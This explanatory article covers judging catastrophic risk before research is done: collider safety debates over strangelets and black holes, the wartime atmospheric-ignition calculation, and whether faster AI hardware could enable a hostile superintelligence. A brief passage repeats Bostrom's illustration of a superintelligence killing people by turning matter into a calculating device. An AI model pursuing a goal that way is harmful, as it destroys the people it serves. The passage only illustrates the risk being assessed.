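# Forecasting whether research could cause a catastrophe before it is done, in particle physics and computer hardware

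## What has to be judged before the research is done

Pre-research risk assessment means judging, before an experiment or development goes ahead, how likely it is to cause great harm and how great that harm would be. Most research needs little of it, because the accidents that do happen are small enough to learn from. In a few fields, however, people have feared that the first failure would kill everyone, or nearly everyone. In the 1940s, some physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and similar questions arose around 1999 and again in 2008 about two new particle colliders. In computer hardware, the feared harm is less direct, because a faster chip harms nobody by itself but could help somebody build an artificial intelligence that humans cannot control.

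### Why experience cannot supply the answer

Engineers usually learn how dangerous a machine is by watching parts of it fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes two early failures at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2007 a magnet unit blew apart during a test because of a design defect that four engineering reviews had missed. In 2008 a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. CERN repaired the machine, refitted it over two years and by 2015 was running it close to its design energy.

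Nobody can repair a catastrophe that ends human life. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a policy of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work where nobody survives the first mistake. Past cases can't be used to estimate the risk either. An insurer can price car accidents from a long record of past ones, but anyone alive to check will find no past human extinctions, however high the risk was. A record of safe running does build up once a machine is working. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, made over 300 trillion collisions between 2000 and its closure in February 2026, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026). Nobody had that evidence in 1999, and getting it required running the collider and taking the risk.

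The judgement therefore rests on what people know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as a real risk for those who had to decide on it, even though physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have burned. The decision depends on the best current judgement of the probability, and ignorance can keep that above zero even when the danger does not exist. Johnson adds that the assessment may need knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. For instance, one reason to think that tiny black holes would be harmless is that theory predicts they evaporate. No experiment has confirmed this, and the LHC was one of the places where physicists might have checked it.

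### Danger from the experiment and danger from the result

In some cases the experiment itself would do the harm. A collider that started a runaway process would destroy the Earth regardless of what its operators intended or how anyone used the data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg note in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that people can avoid this risk entirely by not turning the machine on.

In other cases, people fear the result of a harmless experiment because it lets others do something dangerous. Bostrom gives an example from biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar alteration would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers published their work openly. Containing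 the altered virus in the laboratory guards against the danger from the experiment, but not against the danger that someone will use the published method.

Whether a particle collision can destroy the planet depends on the laws of physics, and the answer is the same for every laboratory. To judge whether a new chip will lead to disaster, an assessor has to predict who will buy it, what they will build and how careful they will be, as well as what would happen without it. If one company shelves a design, a competitor may sell something similar a year later, in which case shelving it removed at most a year's worth of risk.

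### Colliders and cosmic rays

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide. RHIC mostly used the nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success*, its collisions in effect melted the nuclei's protons and neutrons and freed the quarks and gluons inside them. The LHC mostly collides single protons, and sometimes lead nuclei.

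Physicists measure the energy of a collision in electron volts (eV). One eV is the energy that one electron gains from a one-volt battery, and a TeV is a trillion eV. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* compares the energy of a single LHC proton to about that of a mosquito in flight. The collision is unusual because it concentrates so much energy in so small a space. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven's critics prompted, explains that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fast ball in baseball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment.

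This is why published sources give two very different collision energies for RHIC. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) Enters 25th and Final Run* gives 200 billion eV, or 0.2 TeV, for gold collisions, which is the energy per colliding pair of nucleons (protons or neutrons). A gold nucleus has 197 nucleons, so two nuclei collide with a total energy of about 40 TeV. The LHC was designed to collide protons at 14 TeV, or 7 TeV per proton, and reached 13 TeV in 2015.

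The LHC is now shut for an upgrade. Its successor, the High-Luminosity LHC, is planned to start in 2030 and is mainly meant to produce many more collisions, according to Conover's *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation* (2026). CERN also plans a ring of about 91 kilometres for the 2040s, according to Mediafax's *CERN oprește din nou cel mai mare accelerator de particule din lume* (2026). Physicists have proposed that a later proton machine in that tunnel reach about 100 TeV.

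Collisions of this kind also happen in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from outer space, mostly protons with some heavier nuclei, and they constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. They can be compared with a collider by their collision energy, which is the energy available to make new particles. When two equal beams meet head-on, the collision energy is the sum of the two colliding particles' energies. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For a proton of energy E striking a proton at rest, the collision energy is roughly √(2 × E × m), where m is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, about 0.94 billion eV. Matching the LHC's 14 TeV therefore takes a cosmic ray of about 10¹⁷ eV.

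| Collision | Collision energy | Energy needed to match it by striking matter at rest |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC, gold on gold | 0.2 TeV per pair of nucleons | 2 × 10¹³ eV per nucleon |
| LHC, proton on proton | 14 TeV (design) | 10¹⁷ eV |
| Proposed proton collider | 100 TeV | 5 × 10¹⁸ eV |
| Most energetic cosmic rays, if protons | about 430 TeV | 10²⁰ eV |

The matching energy for RHIC comes from Jaffe and colleagues. The matching energy for the LHC and the 10²⁰ eV figure for the most energetic cosmic rays come from CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The other values follow from the formula. The condition "if protons" matters because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among its nucleons, which makes the margin for a 100 TeV machine much narrower.

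### Compute and superintelligence

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run an AI system. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the system predicts or performs well on a huge body of examples. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion words or pieces therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a new chip doubles price-performance, the amount of calculation that one dollar of hardware buys, the same budget pays for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

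Hardware matters to AI risk mainly because larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems. Capability also depends on methods, since better ones can achieve the same results with less compute. Running a finished system also takes compute, and enough hardware to run many copies may exist before anyone writes the software, a situation known as hardware overhang.

The feared outcome is a hostile superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and with goals that conflict with human survival. Such a system need not hate people to be hostile in this sense. In Bostrom's illustration, somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom lists this and physics disasters as separate ways humanity could go extinct.

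### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

Safety reports use probabilities in two ways that readers easily confuse. A risk estimate is a best judgement of the probability of a catastrophe, while a risk bound is an upper limit on that probability, based on the argument given.

Bounds on a risk typically come from something that hasn't happened. Suppose cosmic rays have already made n collisions like the ones a laboratory is planning, with no catastrophe. If each had a probability q of causing one, the chance that none of them did would be about e^(−qn), which is 37% when qn is 1 and less than 1% when qn is 5. An assessor can therefore rule out any q much larger than 1/n. For a machine that will make m collisions, where m is far smaller than n, the probability of disaster can hardly be more than a few times m/n. Every smaller value, including zero, fits the evidence at least as well. Kent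 (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the published figures for RHIC were bounds, and that the true risk was precisely zero if current theory is right.

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and its probability is at most one in a billion, expected deaths are at most 8, though the true risk could be zero. Eight deaths is not a possible outcome, because either everyone dies or no one does. The figure is useful for comparing a remote disaster with ordinary accidents, and it shows that a bound of one in a billion is less comforting than it sounds.

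Kent advises reading a bound on the probability of catastrophe by assuming that the probability is as high as the bound allows. If people would refuse to go ahead knowing that the probability was exactly one in a billion, then a bound of one in a billion is not enough reassurance on its own, though theoretical arguments may add to it. This seems right for a bound, but it would be a mistake to treat the same number as a forecast and report that a collider "will kill eight people on average".

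### The steps of an assessment

An assessment of a collider goes through seven steps.

1. Name the mechanism. "Something might go wrong" gives nobody anything to test. The collider debates settled on three scenarios: strangelets (hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei), microscopic black holes, and vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It helps to split a scenario into its conditions. Jaffe and colleagues found four that dangerous strangelets would have to meet, and the failure of any one of them makes the collider safe from that scenario.

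2. Test the mechanism against known physics. Sometimes this nearly settles the matter. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity between the colliding particles would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10²², hopelessly short of what a black hole requires. For vacuum decay they thought theory strongly reassuring but could not get an unequivocal bound from it.

3. Look for natural versions of the experiment. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of 10¹⁷ eV or more have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. (CERN's public page says about a million; the argument survives either figure.) The match is imperfect, since new particles from a collider tend to move slowly and could stay on Earth, while those from cosmic rays mostly fly on.

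4. Correct for bias in that evidence. Had a cosmic ray destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it, so the Earth's own survival is weaker evidence than it looks. This is an observer selection effect.

5. Allow for error in the argument. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows in that case, the probability comes to just over one in a million.

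6. Compare the result with an agreed limit. Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to say what probability would be acceptable. Kent wanted limits that people had generally agreed on well before any particular experiment came up.

7. Decide who judges. The people who understand a collider best are often those who hope to use it, and Kent asked for experts with no stake in the outcome. In practice somebody makes this choice at the start, by commissioning the report, and it colours all the other steps.

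### What carries over to hardware

As in particle physics, forecasters can name a mechanism by which computer hardware research could cause a catastrophe, but this one includes human decisions. A chip lowers the price of compute, a company uses the saving for a larger training run, the run produces a superintelligence, and its makers fail to control it. Physics can test only the beginning of this chain, by showing whether a proposed chip is possible and how fast it might be. No established theory predicts how much compute a superintelligence needs or how likely it is to be hostile.

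Computer hardware research has no natural counterpart, since astronomers have not observed anything that has been building superintelligences for billions of years. Past generations of chips were harmless, but no superintelligence existed to run on them, so their record doesn't show that later chips will be safe. Without such evidence, forecasters lose the usual basis for a small upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. There is also little evidence left to correct for observer selection, though the correction would still apply to an argument that AI must be safe because it has not killed us yet.

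That leaves estimates by informed people, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends relying on them. It argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to extract them from qualitative judgements, but that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Ord and colleagues propose an adjustment for possible error, but it matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. In their own example, it might move a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. The probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes, so the doubt is mainly about the estimate itself.

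Computer hardware research also needs an agreed limit on risk and judges without a stake in the research, but both are harder to get than in particle physics. CERN's management could commission one report on one machine, but many companies in several countries design chips. Each advance is also a small part of a long series, so judges would have to estimate how much that advance alone changes the risk and compare that change with the limit.

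## Testing a feared chain reaction against known physics, from the first atomic bomb

According to Kent, an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere seems to have been the first possible catastrophe of this kind that scientists seriously examined. Three of them wrote down their calculation, so readers today can see how much a test against known physics can settle.

### How the fear arose and who calculated

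In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, led a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California, in discussing how an atomic bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among those present. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a second kind of bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). This led him to ask whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

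Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, told the story in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). Oppenheimer thought the possibility was terrible and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He said that he soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, and that Konopinski later did much better calculations.

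Compton remembered more worry. He was a leading expert on how light and electrons exchange energy, which largely determines how fast very hot air cools. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports from his memoir that he and Oppenheimer talked at a lakeside house in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments. Wiescher and Langanke place this conversation in the summer of 1942, and Bethe gives the same year in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, though Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to 1943.

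*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller that stayed secret until the 1970s, contains the calculation people usually cite. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, so it does not show exactly what physicists knew at the time of the test. Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. In October 1945, however, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the conclusions before the test had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe later played down the concern that remained in 1945.

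### The calculation, step by step

A nuclear fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures. They called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the "safety factor", and the fire goes out if this factor is above 1.

They started with the gain. Nitrogen is the main component of air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the reaction that releases most energy leaves a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy of motion. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is

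gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and Q is the energy released by each reaction, 17.7 MeV. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the nuclei's cross section σ multiplied by their relative speed v, averaged over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The cross section is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and doubling it doubles the number of reactions.

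Nobody had measured this cross section. The three physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. That gave 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They then did the calculation twice, once with this value at every energy and once with a lower value at low energies, because slow nuclei rarely overcome the repulsion between their positive charges.

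The next step was to calculate the energy losses. Fusion products share their energy with other nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. When an electron swerves near a nucleus, it emits X-rays, which carry energy out of the hot region because air is transparent to them. The electrons take time to heat up, so they stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than they would at the same temperature. The calculation allowed for this lag, although it makes ignition easier.

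The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was enormous in moderately hot air, where hardly any nuclei overcome their repulsion, but it shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report's lowest safety factor, about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or roughly 120 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, the formula above gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus, so with that safety factor the loss would be around 2.1 million.

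Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, though some would yield less, and at first that the products deposited all their energy where they were produced. They also checked whether steam from a heated ocean could add dangerous amounts of hydrogen, and found that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen would contribute less than they had already assumed for nitrogen alone.

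They then asked whether a bomb could produce the dangerous temperature. The heated region has to be large, or the fusion products escape before they can heat it. They calculated that to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, a fission bomb would have to completely burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material, even if all its energy went into the air. They expected no more than about 1% of the energy to do so. They noted that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous because it would give off less of its energy as radiation.

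In a large enough fireball, X-rays on their way out also hit hot electrons and carry off some of the electrons' energy, an effect called Compton scattering. A growing fireball would therefore cool faster. According to the report's summary, this effect would make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

Bethe (1946) had reached the same answer a few months earlier with an argument the public could follow. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, so the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees. The centres of ordinary stars are about 20 million degrees, and even there the main reactions take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel. A star keeps burning because its radiation escapes very slowly, whereas a small volume of hot water loses its radiation almost at once. Bethe estimated that at 20 million degrees the most probable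 reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace this loss.

### Reservations and later checks

LA-602's conclusion is less confident than its summary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and an unlimited spread even less likely. But they had modelled the burning as a simple advancing front, and Kent points out that they left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

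In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit's group to redo the calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found better ways to treat some of the physics but reached essentially the same conclusion. This checked the calculation, but someone still had to measure the cross section.

To measure how likely nitrogen nuclei are to fuse, the US government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that started running in 1952. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why they were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei were less likely to fuse than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, while Wiescher, writing alone, describes the same measurements as confirming Teller's estimates. The two descriptions agree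 if Teller's value is treated as an upper limit, which is what he had calculated.

Physicists took until the 1970s to address the possibility of a more complicated kind of burning, when a group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out what any self-spreading nuclear detonation in an atmosphere would need. Their paper, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, covers fronts in which the hot gas and the radiation have similar temperatures and fronts in which the gas is much hotter. It concludes that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. According to Wellerstein, the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and the bomb would have to be far more powerful than anything people could build. Igniting even those altered oceans would take a yield of at least tens of millions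 of megatons, while the largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

### Why a safety margin is not a probability

A safety factor of 1.6 means that the calculated losses are 60% larger than the gains. To estimate the probability of ignition from this, someone would also have to judge how far the calculated ratio might be from the true one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1.6 had been a best estimate and that errors in it followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a typical error were a factor of two, there would be about a one in four chance that the true ratio was below 1 and the air could burn. If a typical error were 10%, the chance would be less than one in a million. Setting off the bomb with a margin of 1.6 might be defensible if the typical error were 10%, but it would be madness if the error were a factor of two.

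Neither figure would have been the risk from a real bomb. The 1.6 came from deliberately pessimistic inputs, so the true ratio was probably higher. It also applied only at about 120 billion degrees, and the air around an early atomic bomb was more than ten thousand times cooler. To estimate the risk, an assessor would have to multiply the chance of reaching the dangerous temperature by the chance that losses would then be smaller than gains.

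With a margin as large as Bethe's factor of 10²⁶, ordinary errors in the inputs stop mattering, and most of the remaining risk is that the argument has left something out. Bomb designers left out an important reaction when they predicted the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The ratio of losses to gains doesn't measure how often physicists make mistakes like that, so Bethe's factor can't be turned directly into a risk of one in 10²⁶.

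Soon after the war, Time magazine reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This seems right as physics, and the later work supports it. Anyone deciding in 1945 still had to allow for a mistake in the physics, though Bethe gave good reasons for confidence. The reactions involved energies below those normally used in laboratories, where the theory had a good record, and even the strongest possible resonance (a sharp rise in the reaction rate at one energy) would have left a safety margin of many powers of ten.

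### Compton's three in a million

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million. She wrote that the figure was "slightly less", so the work went on.

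Kent looked for the source of this figure in LA-602 but found no estimate of the risk and no result from which to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe also held that the analysis could not produce a meaningful probability, because no plausible bomb could create the conditions for ignition.

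Compton may never have given the figure. Nautilus reports that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him, and that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he could easily have corrected such a damaging story and apparently never tried. If he did, the figure is evidence of how much risk he was willing to accept, but not of how much anyone should accept or how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere.

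There are several reasons to doubt the probability in Buck's account. She does not explain how it was calculated. A calculation would have needed a count of comparable cases or a stated range of errors in the physics, and physicists in 1945 had no earlier atomic explosions to count. The probability also falls just below the limit, which is an odd coincidence in a problem where the margins run to many powers of ten. Buck does not make clear whether the limit applied to one explosion or to the whole project. The figure was published fourteen years after the test and came from a man who, according to Bethe, had never seen the calculations.

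Repetition made Buck's figure look better established than it was. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as grounds for alarm. In 2001 Yudkowsky, unable to find a reputable source, asked an internet mailing list who had set the odds and how, in *Igniting the atmosphere ref*. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's. Someone with the original calculation could have caught that error by redoing it, but this number can be checked only against Buck's article.

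## Using cosmic rays to limit the risk from strangelets

Physicists could show from well-understood physics that the air will not burn. They know less about strangelets, because nobody has seen one and nobody can solve the theory of quark matter exactly, so they also used the comparison with cosmic rays.

The worry reached the public through Scientific American, which received many letters after it described RHIC in March 1999. In July it printed one from a reader who asked whether the collider might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later co-wrote the RHIC review with Jaffe, dismissed that idea in his reply but brought up strangelets. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, quotes him as calling strangelet production "a speculative but quite respectable possibility".

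### What would make a strangelet dangerous

Protons and neutrons contain only the two lightest kinds of quark, up and down. The strange quark is heavier, and particles that contain it normally decay within about a nanosecond. In dense quark matter, however, strange quarks can lower the total energy. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so when many up and down quarks crowd together, some must occupy high-energy states. If a few of them turn into strange quarks, those can occupy low-energy states instead.

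In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that this saving might outweigh the strange quark's extra mass, which would make strange matter more stable than iron. According to *Abnormal dense and dilute nuclear systems* (2025), he estimated that matter made of three kinds of quark would have about 90% as much energy per quark as matter made of two. Ordinary nuclei could still exist if he was right, because dozens of quarks in an iron nucleus would have to become strange at almost the same moment for it to become a strangelet. Changing only one or two raises the nucleus's energy.

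Kent lists five conditions for a disaster, all of which must hold:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Negatively charged strangelets exist and can stay stable as they grow.
3. A collider can make one.
4. The strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then consumes ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction.

A strangelet's charge determines whether it would repel or attract nuclei, which are positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the wall of the collider like an unusual heavy atom, repelling other nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that one with six units of charge would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature about once every 10^200,000 seconds. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. That would make the strangelet positive for a while, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and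 then absorb the next nucleus.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) follows this growth further. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. Above about 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom, and gravity and heat could keep it growing whatever its charge. It might end up with the mass of the Earth and a radius of around 100 metres.

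### The theoretical case against it

The forces between quarks in strange matter mostly push them apart. In physicists' models, strange matter is stable only if one parameter, the energy needed to keep quarks free inside a region of space, is set below its usual values. Jaffe and colleagues therefore called stability unlikely but not impossible.

Small lumps are also less stable because a larger share of their quarks is at the surface, where quarks are less tightly bound. Ellis and colleagues cite estimates that this adds about 50 MeV of energy per baryon (a group of three quarks) to a strangelet of 20 baryons, and 85 MeV to one of 10. Nuclei are held together by only a few MeV per baryon, so a strangelet small enough to come out of a collider would probably fall apart.

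A negative charge is even less likely. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would make strange matter neutral, but strange quarks are heavier and so should be scarcer, which leaves a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to break the matter apart. Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, added that strange quarks are especially scarce near a strangelet's surface. He concluded that strangelets of intermediate size are positive even if large amounts of strange matter are negative, so a small negative strangelet could not grow through that range. This is a strong argument if the model behind it is right. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues still said that there was no rigorous proof that a stable strangelet must be positive.

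The hardest step may be making a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, and the debris of a heavy-ion collision is more than ten times too hot for them. Physicists compare making one this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. A negatively charged strangelet also needs many strange quarks. A strangelet of 20 baryons contains 22 strange quarks if its charge is −1, compared with 12 if its charge is +4.

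Jaffe and colleagues used experiments in which protons and neutrons stuck together after a collision to estimate the odds of making a strangelet. Each added baryon made a clump about 50 times rarer, and they assumed that each strange quark made it another 5 times rarer. This gives odds of about one in 10⁴⁶ per collision for a negatively charged strangelet of 20 baryons. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years would then have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of making one. They considered this a generous overestimate because it assumes that the clump turns into strange matter once it has formed.

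### Why cosmic-ray debris moves fast

Cosmic rays that hit the Moon offer a check that does not depend on all this theory, but the check is incomplete because their debris moves differently from RHIC's. At RHIC, a strangelet from the middle of the debris could be almost at rest in the laboratory, like the wreck of two equal cars that crash head-on. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon drives its debris forward, as a speeding car does when it hits a parked one. At the same collision energy, a strangelet from the middle of that debris would move at about 99.995% of the speed of light.

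A strangelet that fast would almost certainly break up as it passed through rock. Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets should be about as fragile as nuclei, and that they would have a fair chance of surviving collisions only below about a tenth of the speed of light. Similarly, the formula that Jaffe and colleagues used gives a strangelet of 20 baryons with one unit of negative charge about a one in six chance of coming to rest intact if it starts at a tenth of the speed of light, and less than a one in a thousand chance if it starts at a fifth.

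Earlier laboratory experiments are also an incomplete test of the risk at RHIC. Dar and colleagues estimated that RHIC would need a century to match the number of collisions in NA50, a CERN experiment that fired lead nuclei at a fixed lead target. NA50 caused no catastrophe, but its collisions had less energy than RHIC's, and their debris flew forward, as it does when cosmic rays hit a stationary target.

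### The bound from the Moon

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon because it has no atmosphere. On Earth, cosmic rays mostly hit the light nuclei of the air, which are poor material for making strangelets, while lunar soil contains plenty of iron. They calculated that over 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei with energies of at least 10 GeV (10 billion eV) per nucleon have struck iron nuclei on the Moon. An energy of 10 GeV per nucleon is roughly that of the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at fixed targets.

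They then had to allow for strangelets breaking up before they stopped. They assumed that strangelets emerge mainly among the fragments of the original nuclei, where most of the baryons are. On the Moon, the fragments of the struck nucleus are slow, so some strangelets would survive. At RHIC, both nuclei are moving, so most strangelets would be too fast to survive. Depending on how sharply production falls off at the lowest speeds, a strangelet's chance of stopping intact was between three times higher and about 300,000 times lower on the Moon than at RHIC. To be cautious, they assumed it was a million times lower.

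This leaves 10²² useful collisions on the Moon. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 in 100 billion. The other figures come from counting fewer of the Moon's collisions as useful.

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Total in 5 billion years | After allowing for break-up | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy or more | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
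| Iron on iron, RHIC energy or more | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy or more | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy or more | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

Counting only cosmic rays with at least RHIC's energy weakens the bound about 500,000 times, because such energetic rays are rare. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold weakens it 100,000 times, because they are that much rarer than iron. Applying both requirements leaves no bound. Jaffe and colleagues relied most on the strongest bound, which has neither requirement, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at AGS energies and thought iron a reasonable substitute for gold.

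### The bound from supernovae

To avoid relying on any of this, Dar and colleagues assumed the worst about speed, namely that strangelets form only in the middle of the debris. They also assumed that strangelets form only in collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or above. They then looked for natural head-on collisions, which occur in the space between the stars when two cosmic rays with nearly equal energies meet from nearly opposite directions.

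Such collisions are very rare, but a galaxy is large and old. Let p be the chance that one of these collisions makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that over 10 billion years about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets would build up in each cubic centimetre of space. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space, so the average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.

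One strangelet would be enough to convert the whole star, releasing about a hundred times as much energy as the light and motion of a supernova (an exploding star), so astronomers would notice. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and if they collected their strangelets over 10 billion years, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them would blow up each year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets cause at most half that number, or 0.0025 a year, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total risk is therefore less than 2 in 100 million.

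The conversion might also be slow. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet would convert a Sun-like star in about 130 years, but they didn't want their result to depend on that estimate. If the conversion took billions of years, the stars being converted would be visible as extra light from their galaxy. In the most pessimistic case they considered, the Earth lasts almost until the Sun swallows it, and a star takes a hundred times longer than the Earth to convert. The extra light is then a hundred times fainter, and the bound rises to 2 in a million.

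| Assumption | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Fast destruction, gold-like nuclei, RHIC energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, but with very slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fast destruction, but strangelets break up above 5% of the speed of light | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fast destruction, counting iron nuclei and AGS energies | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Strangelets decay before they reach a star | no bound |

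The figure for a 5% break-up speed follows from Dar and colleagues' formula, in which halving that speed weakens the bound eightfold. The figure for iron is Jaffe and colleagues' own adjustment.

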